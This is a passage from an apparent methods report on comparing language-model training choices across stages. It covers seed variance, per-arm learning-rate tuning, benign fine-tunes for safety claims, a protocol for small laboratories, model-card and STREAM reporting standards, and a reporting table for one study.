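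| Include one benign fine-tune for safety claims | Models that look equally safe at release can differ afterwards | One short fine-tune and safety test per model |
| Recheck contamination after post-training | The advantage from leaked questions can disappear and return | Rewritten questions, or a search of the training data |
| Release checkpoints and question-level results from each stage | Others can run the comparisons that the original researchers left out | Storage, and some risk of misuse |
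| State which later training the study did not test | Readers learn where the result might fail | One sentence |

Using one format at every stage is the hardest of these to follow completely. The best solution is to test all models in two formats, such as a plain prompt with solved examples and a chat message. If A and B change order between stages within the same format, the format cannot be the only cause. When researchers can't run the chat test on a base model, they can use the plain format at both stages and report the chat test separately.

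Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each arm, because the best rate may differ between arms. When Yano and colleagues tuned the SFT learning rate for each of their 1-billion-parameter models, the model pretrained at a constant rate did best at 3 × 10⁻⁴, while all six models with decaying rates did best at 1 × 10⁻⁴. Using a single rate would have put one side at a disadvantage. Researchers should choose each rate using questions that do not count towards the final score, and use the same number of tuning runs for every arm.

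For seeds, it matters which stage researchers repeat. Suppose each arm has m pretraining runs, and each of these has r fine-tuning runs. If σ_P and σ_F are the standard deviations that pretraining and fine-tuning seeds add to a score, then, leaving aside the choice of questions,

SE(D) = √[2(σ_P²/m + σ_F²/(mr))].

If the standard deviation across pretraining runs (σ_P) and the standard deviation across fine-tuning runs are both 1 point, the difference between two arms with one run of each kind has a standard error of 2 points. Doing five fine-tuning runs from the single pretraining run in each arm reduces this to 1.55, and adding more can't bring it below 1.41. With one pretraining run per arm, researchers can learn which of two checkpoints is better but not whether one pretraining method is better than the other. If they can't repeat a large pretraining run, they can estimate σ_P roughly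 by repeating smaller ones, and report that they are assuming the estimate carries over.

A study should include at least one benign fine-tune. School mathematics is a convenient choice because many studies have used it, but a developer making a strong claim needs to test a broader sample of realistic uses.

Releasing every checkpoint is not always wise, because base models and early post-trained ones may lack the refusals of the finished model. For models with dangerous abilities, the developer could instead give selected outside researchers access to the intermediate checkpoints and publish the results of harmless tests question by question.

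### A version for small laboratories

A laboratory that can't pretrain a large model can still run a useful study by starting from public checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3 or Instella-MoE. To study pretraining data, the laboratory can take a partly trained public checkpoint and continue pretraining it in two branches, as Lu and colleagues did.

A comparison of two arms might then go as follows.

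1. Test both starting models on 1,000 or more questions, in one format that they can handle, and save every answer.
2. Fine-tune each arm at three learning rates, and choose the best rate for each on separate questions. This takes six short runs.
3. Fine-tune each arm at its chosen rate with three new seeds, which takes six more.
4. Repeat the original test on these six models and apply the test for reversals.
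5. For a safety claim, fine-tune the six models on school mathematics and measure their refusals before and after.

That comes to 12 short fine-tuning runs, or 18 with the safety test. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, so the laboratory should treat a borderline result as unresolved. If it can run only one round of testing, it should test after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model is closer to what people will use, although it then can't tell whether the order has changed.

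A small experiment can miss most of an effect, as with the early reflections that Minder and colleagues tested, so a null result from a small model may not hold for larger ones. The headline claim should include the model's size as well as the training stage.

### What existing standards ask for

Two reporting standards cover parts of this. In a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, developers describe a model's version, intended uses, training data and test results, including results for different groups of people. The card covers one released model, so a developer can complete it without reporting how the model scored before post-training or how it would behave after customisation.

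Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers should identify the version they tested, explain how it relates to the released one, state which safeguards were active, and report the uncertainty in their results. These details let readers tell which stage a result belongs to. But because the standard concerns what one model can do, it does not call for repeating the same test at successive stages or comparing two training methods.

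Developers can go beyond both formats without a new standard. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, for example, covers adversarially fine-tuned versions. Labeling every score in a model card with its training stage, and adding one row for a benign fine-tune, would take little space.

### The reporting table for one study

The table below applies the norms to the 8-billion-parameter comparison by Yano and colleagues.

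| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and its stage | A constant learning rate gives a higher average score after SFT |
| Intervention stage | Pretraining |
| Measurement stages | After pretraining and after SFT |
| Tests | Seven question sets before SFT, and AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU after it, with none in common |
| D against late decay to zero | −0.8 points before SFT, +1.4 after |
| Seeds and intervals | One run per schedule, no intervals |
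| Post-training | Same data for every model, with the learning rate tuned for each on AlpacaEval |
| Question-level results | Not reported |
| Benign fine-tune | Not needed, since the study makes no safety claim |
| Contamination check | Not reported |
| Checkpoints released | None reported |
| Later training not tested | Preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, customisation |

The study does several things well: it names SFT as the stage in its title and abstract, measures both stages, and tunes every arm over the same range. The table also shows two less obvious problems. AlpacaEval, which the researchers used to choose the learning rates, makes up a third of the final average. The published list of rates they tried omits 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, although several of the selected models used one of these.

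The missing confidence intervals matter most. AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA have only about 800 questions each, so if the two scores are treated as independent, the choice of questions alone gives the difference after SFT a standard error of roughly 1 point. The test requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors, so a lead of 1.4 points is too small even before counting variation between training runs. Question-level results might narrow the interval enough to change that conclusion. The agreement across the study's six settings is still evidence for the general pattern, but this pair of models alone does not establish a reversal.
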